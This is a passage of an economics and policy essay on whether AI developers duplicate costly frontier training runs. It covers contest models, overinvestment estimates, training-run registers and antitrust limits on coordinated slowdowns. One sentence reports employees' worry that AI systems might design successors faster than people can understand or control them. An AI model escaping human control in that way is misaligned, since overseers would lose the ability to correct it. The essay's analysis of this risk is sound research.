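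Tejas Narechania, a legal scholar, argued in 2022 that machine learning had this cost structure, because training is expensive and each additional answer is cheap. Popular products may also collect more data from their users, which improves the products and attracts more users. RAND's *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, 2024) examined the question for general-purpose models. Goldstein and Salib group this report with other analyses published before DeepSeek's cheap models and before reinforcement learning became the main way to improve capabilities. They think both developments weaken the case for monopoly.

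Korinek and Vipra see a strong tendency towards concentration. They write that the number of developers a market of a given size can support is shrinking fast, although market growth offsets this. They also describe a feedback loop in which a developer with better models uses them to build the next ones faster. Anthropic's practice fits this to some extent. Rao said that the company's own coding product writes more than 90% of its code, and that the compute its employees use could otherwise bring in billions of dollars from customers.

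Goldstein and Salib answer that training costs are small compared with the market. They suggest $1 billion to train GPT-5, perhaps $5 billion to serve its users and more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025. On these figures, several developers could cover their training costs, but a single developer might still be cheaper. The estimate also counts only one training run and leaves out research, which costs much more. OpenAI's total costs in 2025 were $34 billion, against $13.07 billion of revenue, according to press reports that Cape Fear Advisors cites.

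Goldstein and Salib's argument about falling costs is better. They cite an estimate from Epoch AI researchers that the cost of training a model of given quality halves about every eight months. At that rate, a $2 billion run would cost $1 billion to repeat eight months later and $250 million after two years. They accept that the second investment is in some sense a loss, but say it soon becomes too small to matter. This helps justify C's spending, because C can train later for less, but does little to justify B's plan to spend $2 billion at the same time as A.

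Whether duplicated spending is wasteful also depends on whether customers will accept a slightly older model. Rao said that even consumers switch immediately when a new Opus comes out. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but if he is right, cheaper models behind the frontier put little pressure on the price of the best model, and only another frontier developer can put real pressure on it.

The number of developers does not suggest a monopoly so far. A September 2023 draft of Korinek and Vipra's paper described one firm dominating the market. By November 2024, they found fierce competition. Sixteen developers had passed the original GPT-4 within about a year of its release, and xAI had reached the top three seventeen months after its founding. The five incumbents all still appear in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (September 2026).

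That count is weaker evidence than it looks, because investors have been covering losses and may be keeping more developers in business than sales alone could support. But Anthropic had an operating loss of only $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, EconoTimes reports, so at least one developer is close to funding its research from sales while facing several competitors.

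Five surviving developers could still spend more in total than one would. But customers might never benefit from the saving of having only one, because a developer that could serve the market for $7 billion could charge far more if nobody else had a comparable model.

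## Whether competition makes AI developers spend too much

Developers in a race can each spend an amount that makes sense for them individually while spending too much as a group. Each developer counts the customers it would take from rivals as a gain and ignores the rivals' losses. But competition also makes models better and cheaper, and developers don't collect all of that benefit, which can lead them to spend too little. Two studies published in 2026 give conflicting estimates of the net effect.

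### Racing for a fixed prize

Economists often treat a race as a contest in which everyone pays and only the winner collects. Let V be the value of winning, before the cost of competing, and let n be the number of equally able rivals. In the standard version, with what economists call constant returns, a developer's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If it spends x and its rivals together spend y, its expected profit is:

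V × x ÷ (x + y) − x

A developer keeps adding money until another dollar raises its expected winnings by only a dollar. When all n rivals do this, each spends V(n − 1)/n², and their total spending is:

V × (n − 1) ÷ n

If the prize is a market position worth $30 billion, the results are:

| Rivals | Each spends | Total spending | Expected profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | $7.5 billion | $15 billion | $7.5 billion |
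| Three | $6.7 billion | $20 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Five | $4.8 billion | $24 billion | $1.2 billion |

Economists call this rent dissipation because the spending uses up the value of the prize. Two rivals would each do better if both spent $1 billion. Each would still have an even chance of winning and would expect a profit of $14 billion. But if one spent $1 billion, the other could spend about $4.5 billion, raise its chance to 82% and expect a profit of $20 billion. Each knows the other could do this, so neither can safely limit its spending to $1 billion.

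The formula also works if the developers divide the market in proportion to their spending instead of one of them taking it all. In both cases it assumes the spending is useless to society, because the prize is the same size whatever they spend. It leaves out the extra chance of success that several attempts can bring.

In an all-pay auction, another standard model, the highest spender wins for certain and the losers still pay. A rival can beat a predictable budget by spending slightly more, so with two equal rivals and a $30 billion prize, each chooses an amount at random between zero and $30 billion. Each spends $15 billion on average, so expected total spending equals the prize. The expected total is also $30 billion with three or five equal rivals, and none of them expects to make a profit.

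The two models differ in how much a small lead matters. If a developer's chance of winning depends on its spending raised to a power r, total spending is r × V × (n − 1)/n, up to a maximum of V, where V is the value of the prize and n is the number of developers. With two developers, raising r from 1 to 1.5 raises total spending from $15 billion to $22.5 billion, and at r = 2 it equals the full $30 billion value of the prize. AI probably lies between the extremes, because a slightly better AI model wins many customers but not all of them.

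Registering planned training runs changes neither V, which depends on what customers will pay the leading developer, nor n, which depends on how many companies are willing to compete. If B already expected A to train a large model, then under this formula B has no reason to spend less when A registers its run. A public notice could still change what B believes or which developer commits first, but the formula doesn't include either effect.

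A permit could reduce n, the number of competing developers. Two months of idle chip time on a $2 billion run would cost $1.2 billion on the earlier figures, which is all that each of five rivals expects to make. If that led developer C to drop out, total spending would fall from $24 billion to $22.5 billion, and customers would have one fewer developer to choose from. An exclusive claim would reduce n much further for the runs it covered, though developers might then race to register.

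### Paying to be first

Some of the money spent in a real race makes the result arrive sooner. In patent-race models, such as one Glenn Loury published in 1979, whoever makes a discovery first gets the reward, and spending more brings the discovery forward. Society benefits from the time saved, but the winner gets the whole prize.

Suppose developer A will finish a new kind of model in June, and the first developer to finish gains a market position worth $30 billion. Customers would value having the model a month earlier at $200 million. Developer B could justify spending billions to finish in May because it would gain the market position as well as the extra month of sales, but society would gain only the $200 million benefit of having the model a month earlier.

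Bigger prizes attract more spending, even on technology that might do great harm. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below a critical size, but above that size they race even though achieving it has negative expected value. The model implies that consolidation, limits on resources or ways for firms to commit themselves could sometimes help. Naudé, Gries and Dimitri also model the AGI race as a contest and argue that a winner-takes-all prize may produce a less safe system. Both results concern danger rather than duplicated spending, but they show that a developer's willingness to pay for a run is poor evidence that the run is worthwhile.

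### Rivals' losses and customers' gains

The contest formula assumes that everything one developer wins, another loses. Economists use the term "business stealing" for the part of a firm's gain that is only a loss to its rivals. Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston showed in 1986 that business stealing can bring too many firms into a market when each has to pay a fixed cost to enter. Too few firms may enter instead if customers value variety, because a new firm can't charge every customer the full value of having another choice.

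In the earlier example of competing models, B's arrival cut the price from $1 to $0.70 a unit, against a cost of $0.40, and raised yearly sales from 10 billion units to 13 billion. If A and B split the sales equally, the yearly changes are:

- B earns $1.95 billion, before the cost of its run.
- A's profit falls by $4.05 billion, from $6 billion to $1.95 billion.
- Customers gain $3.45 billion, mostly through lower prices.

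B earns $1.95 billion a year from its run, but society gains only $1.35 billion because A loses more than customers gain. B considers only its own earnings. If the models sell for fifteen months, B earns about $2.4 billion, more than the run's $2 billion cost. Society gains only about $1.7 billion over the same period, so the run is wasteful.

B's run might also produce spillovers, which are benefits that others receive without paying. If A and C learned something worth more than about $300 million from it, the run would be worthwhile. So competition causes too much spending when business stealing is larger than customers' gains and spillovers combined, and too little when it is smaller. Theory alone doesn't show which is larger for AI.

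### The BIS estimate of overinvestment

*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, finds that AI investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level in what it calls a conservative baseline. The figure rises to around three times when demand is less elastic, meaning that customers buy little more when prices fall. This is probably because developers with extra capacity then mostly take sales from one another.

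*The AI investment race* models a contest that unfolds over time, in which firms compete for a few dominant positions and commit more capital than the technology's benefits to society justify. The model is calibrated with data from company accounts and disclosed deals. Having several positions to win should soften the competition somewhat. The paper cites a 1996 model by Derek Clark and Christian Riis of contests with several winners. In that model, splitting the $30 billion prize into two equal prizes, with no developer able to win both, would lower five rivals' total spending from $24 billion to about $20 billion.

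The BIS model also includes how firms fund the race, by borrowing and by taking stakes in one another through what the paper calls circular financing. A chip maker might buy shares in an AI developer that has promised to buy its chips. Firms commit early to gain a head start, before they know how much revenue AI will bring in. If revenue disappoints, they may have to sell specialised equipment when few others want it, and one firm's failure can spread to the companies that lent to it or own part of it. In the model, larger booms therefore end in deeper busts, and committing early makes a bust more likely.

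The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* uses this type of contest model to compare two outcomes for investment of between $2 trillion and $4.5 trillion over 2025 to 2030. In the good outcome, AI brings in all the expected revenue, while in the bad one, productivity is 50% lower and some of the financing unwinds. The sector's total surplus, defined as revenue minus capital spending and debt payments, shrinks as investment rises and can become negative in the bad outcome. By this measure, a price cut can look like a loss even when customers gain as much as developers lose, so the comparison is better evidence of the danger to investors than of waste.

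If investment is 1.5 times the efficient level, a third of it is excessive, and if it is three times that level, two thirds is excessive. According to the BIS, the five largest hyperscalers (companies that run enormous data centres) are set to spend over $1 trillion on AI-related capital projects in 2025 and 2026. If a third of that were excessive, the excess would be more than $330 billion. A register of training runs would prevent little of the excess that concerns the BIS, because the data centre would still be there if a run were cancelled.

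### How quickly a model loses its customers

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) studied sales of finished models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where people who build applications can buy access to models from almost every major developer. Buyers can switch models by changing one piece of text in a program. The researchers reconstructed weekly sales from archived web pages and matched them with prices and test scores for 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026.

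The analysis treats each model version as a separate product whose abilities never change. A version is "frontier" if it ranks in the top tenth of available versions by capability at launch. Because sales take a few weeks to build up, the decline is measured from four weeks after launch. Twelve weeks from that point, the median frontier version has lost half of its share of the marketplace's revenue. After twenty weeks it has lost three quarters, and after a year it has about 4% of its original share left.

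How quickly a frontier version loses share depends on the work. In programming, which makes up about half of the classified traffic, its share halves in nine weeks, while in translation it does not fall at all during the first year. These buyers can also switch unusually easily, and Zhang and colleagues expect large companies with negotiated contracts to switch more slowly.

A frontier version that loses share on OpenRouter does not necessarily lose revenue, because the marketplace grew about twelvefold over a typical version's first year. The median version still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than it had at the start. But OpenRouter's revenue grew faster than the largest developers' revenue. If it had grown only as fast as theirs, the median version's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

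Newer versions from rival developers took about four fifths of the share that older models lost. A developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on the statistical model's assumption about how closely they compete with their predecessors. Price cuts accounted for almost none of the loss. A developer therefore has strong reasons to keep releasing new models even if its existing ones still work well.

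The rapid decline makes it hard for a single version to repay its cost. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a version with a 60% profit margin must reach annualised revenue of 2.6 to 3.1 times its development cost about a month after launch. For a $2 billion run, that is $5.2 billion to $6.2 billion. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year, so an incumbent might manage that, but C would find it very difficult with its first large model.

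But developers don't depend on a single version, because much of the work behind one version carries over to the next. A developer's lead in capability shrinks by roughly 40% to 50% a year, much more slowly than a single version loses revenue share. The $30 billion prize in the contest makes more sense as the value of staying ahead through several versions. On the same assumptions about margins and growth, a single version would need annualised revenue of roughly $77 billion to $94 billion to earn that much.

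### Why the marketplace study finds too little investment

It may seem odd that a market with such rapid turnover could invest too little. But when a better model arrives, customers benefit as well as the developer that made it. Zhang and colleagues compare the profit that an improvement takes from rivals with the part of its value that customers keep. They assume that buyers choose between models according to capability, price and personal fit, and that developers set prices to maximise profit given their rivals' prices. The ratio is then:

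business stealing ÷ customers' uncaptured gain = (1 − s₀ − s) ÷ (1 − s)

Here s is one leading developer's market share, and s₀ is the share of an alternative sold at cost. In theory the alternative is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, but in the data s₀ covers free services and many smaller models. With three leading developers at 27% each and the alternative at 19%, the ratio is 0.74, so rivals lose 74 cents of profit for every dollar of value that customers keep. If rivals' spending is held fixed, a small improvement is worth 17% more to society than to the developer that pays for it.

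The difference comes from customers who switch from the alternative. They gain from a better model, but no rival loses profit because nobody was profiting from the alternative. As the alternative's share fell after May 2025, the ratio rose from 0.64 to 0.79, which weakens the case that developers invest too little. Better open-weight models would lower the ratio again.

The formula can't produce a ratio above one if the alternative has any customers. The assumptions about demand and pricing therefore guarantee a finding of too little investment, and the data determine only the size of the shortfall. Zhang and colleagues also calculate the ratio without the pricing assumption, using profit margins of 40% to 80% and several estimates of how sensitive buyers are to price. The results range from 0.15 to 0.89. This is better evidence, because a ratio above one was possible. But they had no price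 experiment to measure buyers' sensitivity, and they could not observe the margins of closed-model developers. They based their range for margins on open-weight models, for which they could compare the developer's price with that of the cheapest company running the same model.

Holding rivals' spending fixed is a serious limitation in a study of a race. The researchers therefore also built a game in which two developers decide each month whether to release a new version, and each responds to the other. They compared the outcome with what would be best for society and with what a cartel would choose:

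| Cost of a release, as a share of the market's annual revenue | Releases a year by each competing developer | Best for society | Cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 4 | 6 to 12 | 3 |
| 4% | 1.5 | 3 to 4 | 1.3 |

Competition produces more releases than a cartel would, because each developer wants the other's customers, but fewer than would be best for society. The ranges reflect different estimates of buyers' sensitivity to price. This supports the main finding, though the researchers didn't find the stable pattern they were looking for when release costs were 1% to 3% of revenue. A's $2 billion run could fall in that 1% to 3% range, since it costs just under 3% of Anthropic's annualised revenue and a smaller share of the whole market's.

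In this game the technology also advances at a fixed rate whatever the developers do. They decide when to release a better model, but not how much to spend on research or how many data centres to build. The game can show that developers release new versions too rarely without showing that they spend too little overall.

### Why the two estimates disagree

**What counts as investment.** The BIS is concerned with data centres, chips and the debt that pays for them, while Zhang and colleagues look at the computing power a developer uses to improve its best model. Both could be right, because companies might build too many data centres and still use too little of the capacity to improve models. Computing power would then be cheap, and it might make sense to train more models.

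**Demand.** In the BIS contest, a few firms expect to win dominant positions, and much of the spending determines which firms win them. The marketplace study gives more weight to customers, who benefit from each improvement whoever makes it. It also measures the effect of a small improvement, whereas developers may be planning large ones. By its estimates, a developer that moves slightly ahead of two equal rivals can raise its market share from 27% to 46%, and one that falls behind by the same amount drops to 14%. This makes leaping ahead very attractive and brings the market closer to the BIS contest. Leadership also outlasts any one model. Anthropic had the highest revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks.

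Early commitment and borrowing are central to the BIS estimate. The main calculation by Zhang and colleagues includes neither, and their release game adds rivals' responses but not debt. Their data cover a period of extraordinary growth. If demand stopped growing, the contracts and loans would remain, and spending that looked too low in 2026 could look much too high.

Neither estimate values what developers learn from one another. Zhang and colleagues compare only rivals' lost profits with customers' gains, so including that learning would strengthen their conclusion. The BIS compares investment with the technology's benefits to society, but company accounts don't record what a rival learned for free. The marketplace study is closer to B's decision about a single training run. It gives no reason to assume that cancelling the run would benefit society, although it can't show that any particular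 run is worthwhile.

Better data could narrow the disagreement. Developers could estimate how much customers gain much more reliably by offering different prices to randomly chosen customers. Their billing records could show how much of a new model's revenue comes from rivals' customers and how much from new uses, including at the large companies that OpenRouter doesn't cover. Records of idle chips and rental prices would help show whether there are too many data centres. Developers would also have to reveal how they divide research spending between individual versions and reusable work, which none of them currently does.

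The hardest thing to measure is how much company B changes its budget because of company A. Quarterly notices like those in the Commerce Department's abandoned draft rule could have helped by showing officials B's plans for the next six months, both before and after A announced a new model. Officials would still have had to separate B's reaction to A from its reaction to news that affected both companies, such as a fall in chip prices.

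## How competitors respond when they can see each other's plans

If developer A publishes its plan for a $2 billion training run, developer B might cancel its own similar run, aim it at different customers, speed it up, or agree with A that both will hold back. B's choice depends on how much a second model would earn, how close the two developers are, and whether B believes A will go ahead. Cancelling would save the cost of a duplicate run, but B has good reason to cancel only in fairly narrow circumstances. An agreement to hold back could save much more but could be illegal.

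### When B would cancel

In the earlier example of competing models, a developer selling alone earned $6 billion a year, and two developers selling equivalent models earned $1.95 billion each. If B saves the full $2 billion by cancelling, because other work for its chips is worth that much, its decision depends on how long the models sell before newer ones replace them.

| Months of sales | B's result if A also trains | B's result if A does not | B cancels if it thinks A's run is at least this likely |
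|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Gains $440 million | Gains $5.5 billion | Never cancels |
| 12 | Loses $50 million | Gains $4 billion | 99% |
| 9 | Loses $540 million | Gains $2.5 billion | 82% |
| 6 | Loses $1.03 billion | Gains $1 billion | 49% |

If the models sell for fifteen months, there is room for both, so the notice changes nothing. If they sell for six months, B would cancel if rumours put the chance of A's run at about 50%, so B hardly needs a register. The notice is most useful between these cases. If the models sell for nine months and rumours put the chance of A's run at 70%, B expects to make about $370 million and goes ahead. A notice that raised B's estimate to 95% would lead it to cancel.

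This depends heavily on what else B can do with the chips. If the other work were worth only $1 billion, B would go ahead in the nine-month case even if it were certain of A's plans.

A faces the same figures and would prefer B to cancel. If both go ahead, both lose money, and if both cancel, customers get neither model. A public notice helps only if one of them has a convincing reason to go ahead.

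### Whether B should believe the notice

In the nine-month case, scaring B away is worth about $3 billion to A. If A can file a notice for free and withdraw it without a penalty, it has a reason to file whether or not it has decided to go ahead with the run. B knows this and should discount the notice, which economists would call cheap talk.

A is more convincing when it has already committed money. Suppose A has spent $1.5 billion of the $2 billion and can't get it back. A would lose that $1.5 billion by cancelling but only $540 million by training alongside B, so it will go ahead whatever B does, and B can work this out. In a 1980 paper on how established firms deter new ones, Avinash Dixit made the general point that an investment deters a rival only if it changes what the firm will want to do later.

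Buying chips commits A to a training run less than their price suggests, because A can use them for other work, and a lease that A can cancel early commits it even less. B would learn more from A's spending on data and practice environments for one model, but none of the existing filings cover it. A notice giving the date and the amount of computation mostly confirms that A has the capacity for a large run, which B could probably tell from A's data centres.

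Officials could punish false notices, but an outsider would struggle to distinguish them from honest plans that A later changed because an experiment failed or chip prices moved.

Customers can read a public notice too. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in 1986 that announcing a product early can persuade buyers to wait for it instead of adopting one already on sale. B might therefore lose sales of its current model before A has trained anything.

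### Changing direction or speeding up

When B shares A's market, it earns about a third of what one developer would earn there alone. B would earn about as much alone in a separate market a third of the size. Changing direction makes sense if such a market exists, the notice reveals what A's model is for, and B has not yet paid for data that suits only its original plan. B could still change much of its training recipe six months before training starts.

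But frontier models are general-purpose, so B may need almost the same pre-training for either market. In that case B would spend nearly as much as before. Society would gain a model for neglected customers but lose the price competition B would have brought to A's customers.

B is more likely to speed up if the first model released takes most of the customers and B is close enough to finish first. In the example, a developer selling alone earns $500 million a month, so B would pay up to $1 billion extra, perhaps for chips on expensive short-term contracts, to finish two months before A instead of at the same time. Christopher Harris and John Vickers found in a 1987 model of a race with many steps that rivals try hardest when they are level, and that the one behind eases off as the gap grows. A and B are close, so a notice confirming this could raise spending, but B might give up if the notice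 showed that A was far ahead.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that a company can benefit from entering later because it can use the leader's research, learn what customers want and face less uncertainty about regulation. If B expects to copy most of A's advance cheaply after release, the notice gives B a reason to wait. But waiting may lose B customers. In the marketplace study by Zhang and colleagues, a developer that slips slightly behind its rivals loses about half its market share.

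### What happened in paper, cars and drugs

No one has measured how AI developers respond to registered plans, but there is evidence from industries where companies announce investment or production in advance.

Paper companies often announce new capacity and later abandon the project. In *Cheap Talk and Investment Rivalry in the Pulp and Paper Industry*, Christensen and Caves (1997) studied whether rivals' later announcements affected which North American projects went ahead. Unexpected announcements by rivals made a company more likely to abandon its project in markets with many competitors, but more likely to finish it in concentrated markets. With five developers at the frontier, AI looks more like the concentrated markets.

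The comparison is imperfect because a paper machine can only make paper. A company that finishes one has committed itself to the market for decades, which gives it a strong reason to build before its rivals do. B's chips have other uses, so B should find it easier to abandon a planned training run.

American carmakers used to publish production plans as much as six months ahead, about as early as A would give notice of its run. Doyle and Snyder (1999), in *Information Sharing and Competition in the Motor Vehicle Industry*, compared the plans with rivals' later revisions and eventual output. When one company announced higher production, its competitors tended to raise their own. Doyle and Snyder attribute this to the plan revealing what the company knew about demand. B could likewise take A's notice as evidence that a $2 billion model will find buyers, and decide to train a bigger one.

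The clearest evidence of companies dropping projects comes from drug development. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) examined how companies responded when a competitor's drug failed. It used a difference-in-differences design, which compares how behaviour changed in projects exposed to the news and in projects that were not. Companies responded most strongly when the failed drug was for the same market and used the same technology as their own, becoming more than twice as likely to end their project.

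The failure also left them with one fewer competitor, which should have made continuing more attractive. They stopped anyway, so what they learned about the technology evidently mattered more than the reduced competition.

Krieger measured how drug companies respond to rivals' trial results, though, and a register of planned training runs contains no results. A failed trial is evidence that an approach doesn't work. A notice that a developer plans a $2 billion run shows only that the developer thinks its approach is worth that much, which if anything should encourage rivals. The drug evidence supports telling rivals about failures, which AI developers rarely do.

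### Two models in which information makes races more dangerous

Some researchers worry less about spending than about safety, and in their models it can be harmful for competitors to know more about each other. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the precipice*, assume that several teams are racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability, drawn at random, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so:

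score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of safety. If every team knows the others' capabilities and thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead in capability. With a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If it chose a higher level, the runner-up could overtake it by choosing a safety level of zero.

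The table below shows the model's average chances of disaster for two teams that dislike losing this much. The columns differ in how widely capability can vary relative to the most a team can gain by abandoning safety.

| What each team knows | Capability varies by the same amount | Capability varies by four times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 8% |
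| Its own and its rival's | 67% | 23% |

A developer already knows a good deal about its own capability, so a register's effect would mostly be the difference between the last two rows. The risk is the same in both rows of one column but nearly triples in the other, because a leader that discovers a close rival cuts safety sharply, while one that discovers a distant rival was often already taking full precautions.

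Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager also model how uncertainty about capability affects the risk in technology races between countries. Here too, competitors can trade safety for a better chance of winning, and more information can make the outcome more dangerous. The effect depends on the conditions of the race, so their work doesn't support a general rule that secrecy is safer.

Both models leave out most of what matters for duplicated spending. The teams in *Racing to the precipice* can't cancel their projects, choose another market or save money by dropping out. They run one race with one winner, whereas Askell and colleagues suggest that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. The information in the models is also about capability, and a planned amount of computation is only a rough guide to capability.

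### Holding back together

In the earlier contest for a $30 billion prize, each rival could expect a profit of $14 billion if both kept an agreement to spend only $1 billion apiece, but either could raise its expected profit to $20 billion by breaking the agreement and spending more.

Suppose the competitors repeat the contest with every generation of models, and any cheating permanently ends the arrangement and returns each to an expected profit of $7.5 billion. If they discover cheating after one generation, restraint is more profitable as long as each values a dollar of next-generation profit at 48 cents or more today. If cheating stays hidden for two generations, that threshold rises to 69 cents. More competitors make restraint harder to sustain. With five rivals, the threshold is 65 cents even if they discover cheating after one generation.

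A register makes cheating easier to see. If B learns six months ahead that A plans a larger run, B may be able to respond within the same generation of models, and A would then gain little by breaking the arrangement.

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation on safety more likely, and these also apply to spending. Companies need to trust one another, gain a lot if everyone cooperates, lose a lot if nobody does, lose little if they cooperate and a rival doesn't, and gain little by exploiting a rival that cooperates. A register would help with the last two, because neither A nor B could exploit the other for long. But it wouldn't make them value the same outcome, and the temptation to cheat would remain large in a market where a small lead brings in so many customers.

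*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a safety scheme in which AI developers respond to each other's test results. A developer whose model failed tests for dangerous capabilities would stop training it and delay scheduled runs. Once its competitors heard about the failure, they would pause work on similar models until everyone had adequate precautions in place. The pause might save very little money, because the paper recommends that developers plan ahead to use the idle computing capacity for other projects. It also identifies antitrust law as one of the main obstacles, and suggests that developers could reduce the problem by notifying a third party, such as an auditor or regulator, which would then notify the others.

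### Why competitors should be careful about exchanging plans

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors simply agree to produce less, courts normally treat the agreement as illegal without asking whether it had good effects. The agreement doesn't have to be written or spoken, because a court can infer it from what the companies told each other and did next. This makes exchanging future plans risky. Competitors can use the plans to settle how much each will produce and to check that nobody has cheated.

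In *American Column & Lumber Co. v. United States* (1921), the Supreme Court found a hardwood trade association's arrangement for sharing information illegal, even though its members had no explicit agreement on prices or output. The association's 365 member companies produced about a third of American hardwood. It collected detailed reports of their sales, prices, stocks and output and shared them with all members. It also asked members how much they expected to produce, and its manager warned them against producing too much.

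If two developers sent each other their training schedules every quarter and then both trained fewer models, a court might see something similar to an agreement to restrict output. The developers could argue that a training run is research, not output. But customers buy the resulting models, so fewer runs could plausibly mean fewer or worse products.

Filing with a government differs from an agreement between competitors because each developer acts separately, under a legal requirement, and promises the others nothing. If the agency keeps the notices confidential, developers don't learn what their competitors filed. American law also generally protects companies from antitrust liability when they jointly petition the government, under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine.

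The protection would not cover a private agreement between A and B about what to file. Public notices could also help them coordinate without talking. Suppose A registers a smaller run than expected, its chief executive says the industry should be more disciplined, and B then registers a smaller run too. B may have made its own decision, and parallel behaviour alone is not illegal. But a plaintiff would offer the notices and the remark as evidence of an agreement.

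B breaks no law if it reads A's notice, decides that two similar models can't both make money, and cancels its own run. If it cancels in return for A's promise to drop a different run next year, it has a serious legal problem, even though the amount saved could be the same.

### The dispute over Pacing the Frontier

This became a practical problem for the leading developers in 2026. On 28 July, more than 1,200 of their employees published a statement called Pacing the Frontier. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories asked Washington to support international work on tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. They did not call for an immediate slowdown. They worried that AI systems might soon design their successors faster than people could understand or control them.

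Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* said that everyone might be safer if all the developers slowed down, but one that slowed down alone would risk losing. The incentive is the same as in the $30 billion contest, except that safety is an additional reason for restraint.

The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and collects comments from the people who signed it. Geoff Penington of OpenAI expected a coordinated slowdown to raise antitrust issues, among other difficulties. Jason Wolfe, also of OpenAI, wanted to start with more transparency in the United States about frontier training and the pace of progress. A register of planned runs would fit that request fairly well, although Wolfe thought transparency alone would not solve an international race.

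On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded publicly that day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in northern California, hoping to represent paying subscribers across the country. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs described the responses as agreement with Amodei's proposals and argued that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable.

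The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing among themselves to slow their work for safety. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They also cite the July statement as an early sign of coordination, but that seems the weaker part of their case because the statement was a request to the government. Executives publicly agreeing with one another about how fast to develop their products is a bigger problem for the companies.

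According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* relies on the companies' public statements. The plaintiffs will probably need to show that the executives were making a commitment, not just sharing an opinion. No news outlet appears to have reported a ruling by early December 2026, so the case has not yet settled any legal question.

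Courts have dismissed one such claim about memory chips and let another proceed. In 2022 the federal appeals court that covers California upheld the dismissal of a suit accusing Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron of restricting supply. The judges thought the companies' parallel behaviour and public remarks, which the buyers had cited, were consistent with each company acting independently. In November 2026 a judge in the same district as the AI case let a new supply suit against the three companies proceed. LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit Against Samsung, SK Hynix* (2026) reports that the judge distinguished it from the suit that failed in 2022 and found the alleged conspiracy plausible, though the buyers still have to prove it.

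### Whether developers need an exemption

Amodei anticipated the legal problem. In the September essay, he asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", even if officials did not want to take part in them. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust waiver a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. The developers' best answer is that a waiver limited to safety conversations would not let them fix prices or divide customers. But their request seems to have grown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they have approached Congress and regulators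 about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The administration's term "moat-digging" implies that the companies want to keep competitors out.

Other officials were also skeptical of an antitrust exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to one, according to Huamani.

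The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that, even without a new law, several existing routes leave room for developers to do joint safety work, with different degrees of protection and oversight. His argument is convincing for sharing test methods or warning one another about a dangerous capability. It is much harder to apply to an agreement that B will cancel a $2 billion run, particularly if the main benefit is that A and B save money.

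### Joint research under existing law

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a US law, already gives competitors some protection for telling the government about their plans. Companies that form a joint research venture can notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing their agreement. They must name the members and describe the venture's aims, and the government publishes a notice.

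In return, a private plaintiff who wins an antitrust case over the notified activity can recover only actual damages, plus interest and legal costs, instead of the usual triple damages. If the venture caused customers $500 million of harm, its members would owe about $500 million, not $1.5 billion. The Act also requires courts to weigh a research venture's benefits against its harm to competition, whether or not the members have notified anyone.

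A and B could use this law to train one model together and pay $1 billion each. That would eliminate the duplicate run, but a court could still find that the harm to competition outweighed the benefit. The Act would be far less useful for an agreement to avoid each other's projects. It generally doesn't protect terms that restrict the members' other research, unless they need those terms to prevent misuse of the venture's secrets. A promise by B not to train its own model would therefore need a justification other than saving $2 billion.

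## Whether an exclusive claim would stop duplication or move the race earlier

An exclusive priority claim would legally prevent developer B from repeating developer A's $2 billion run, which the two can't safely arrange by private agreement. No government has tried this with AI, but lawyers and economists have argued since the 1970s over whether patents already prevent duplication this way and, if so, whether they save money.

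### Kitch's case for early, broad rights

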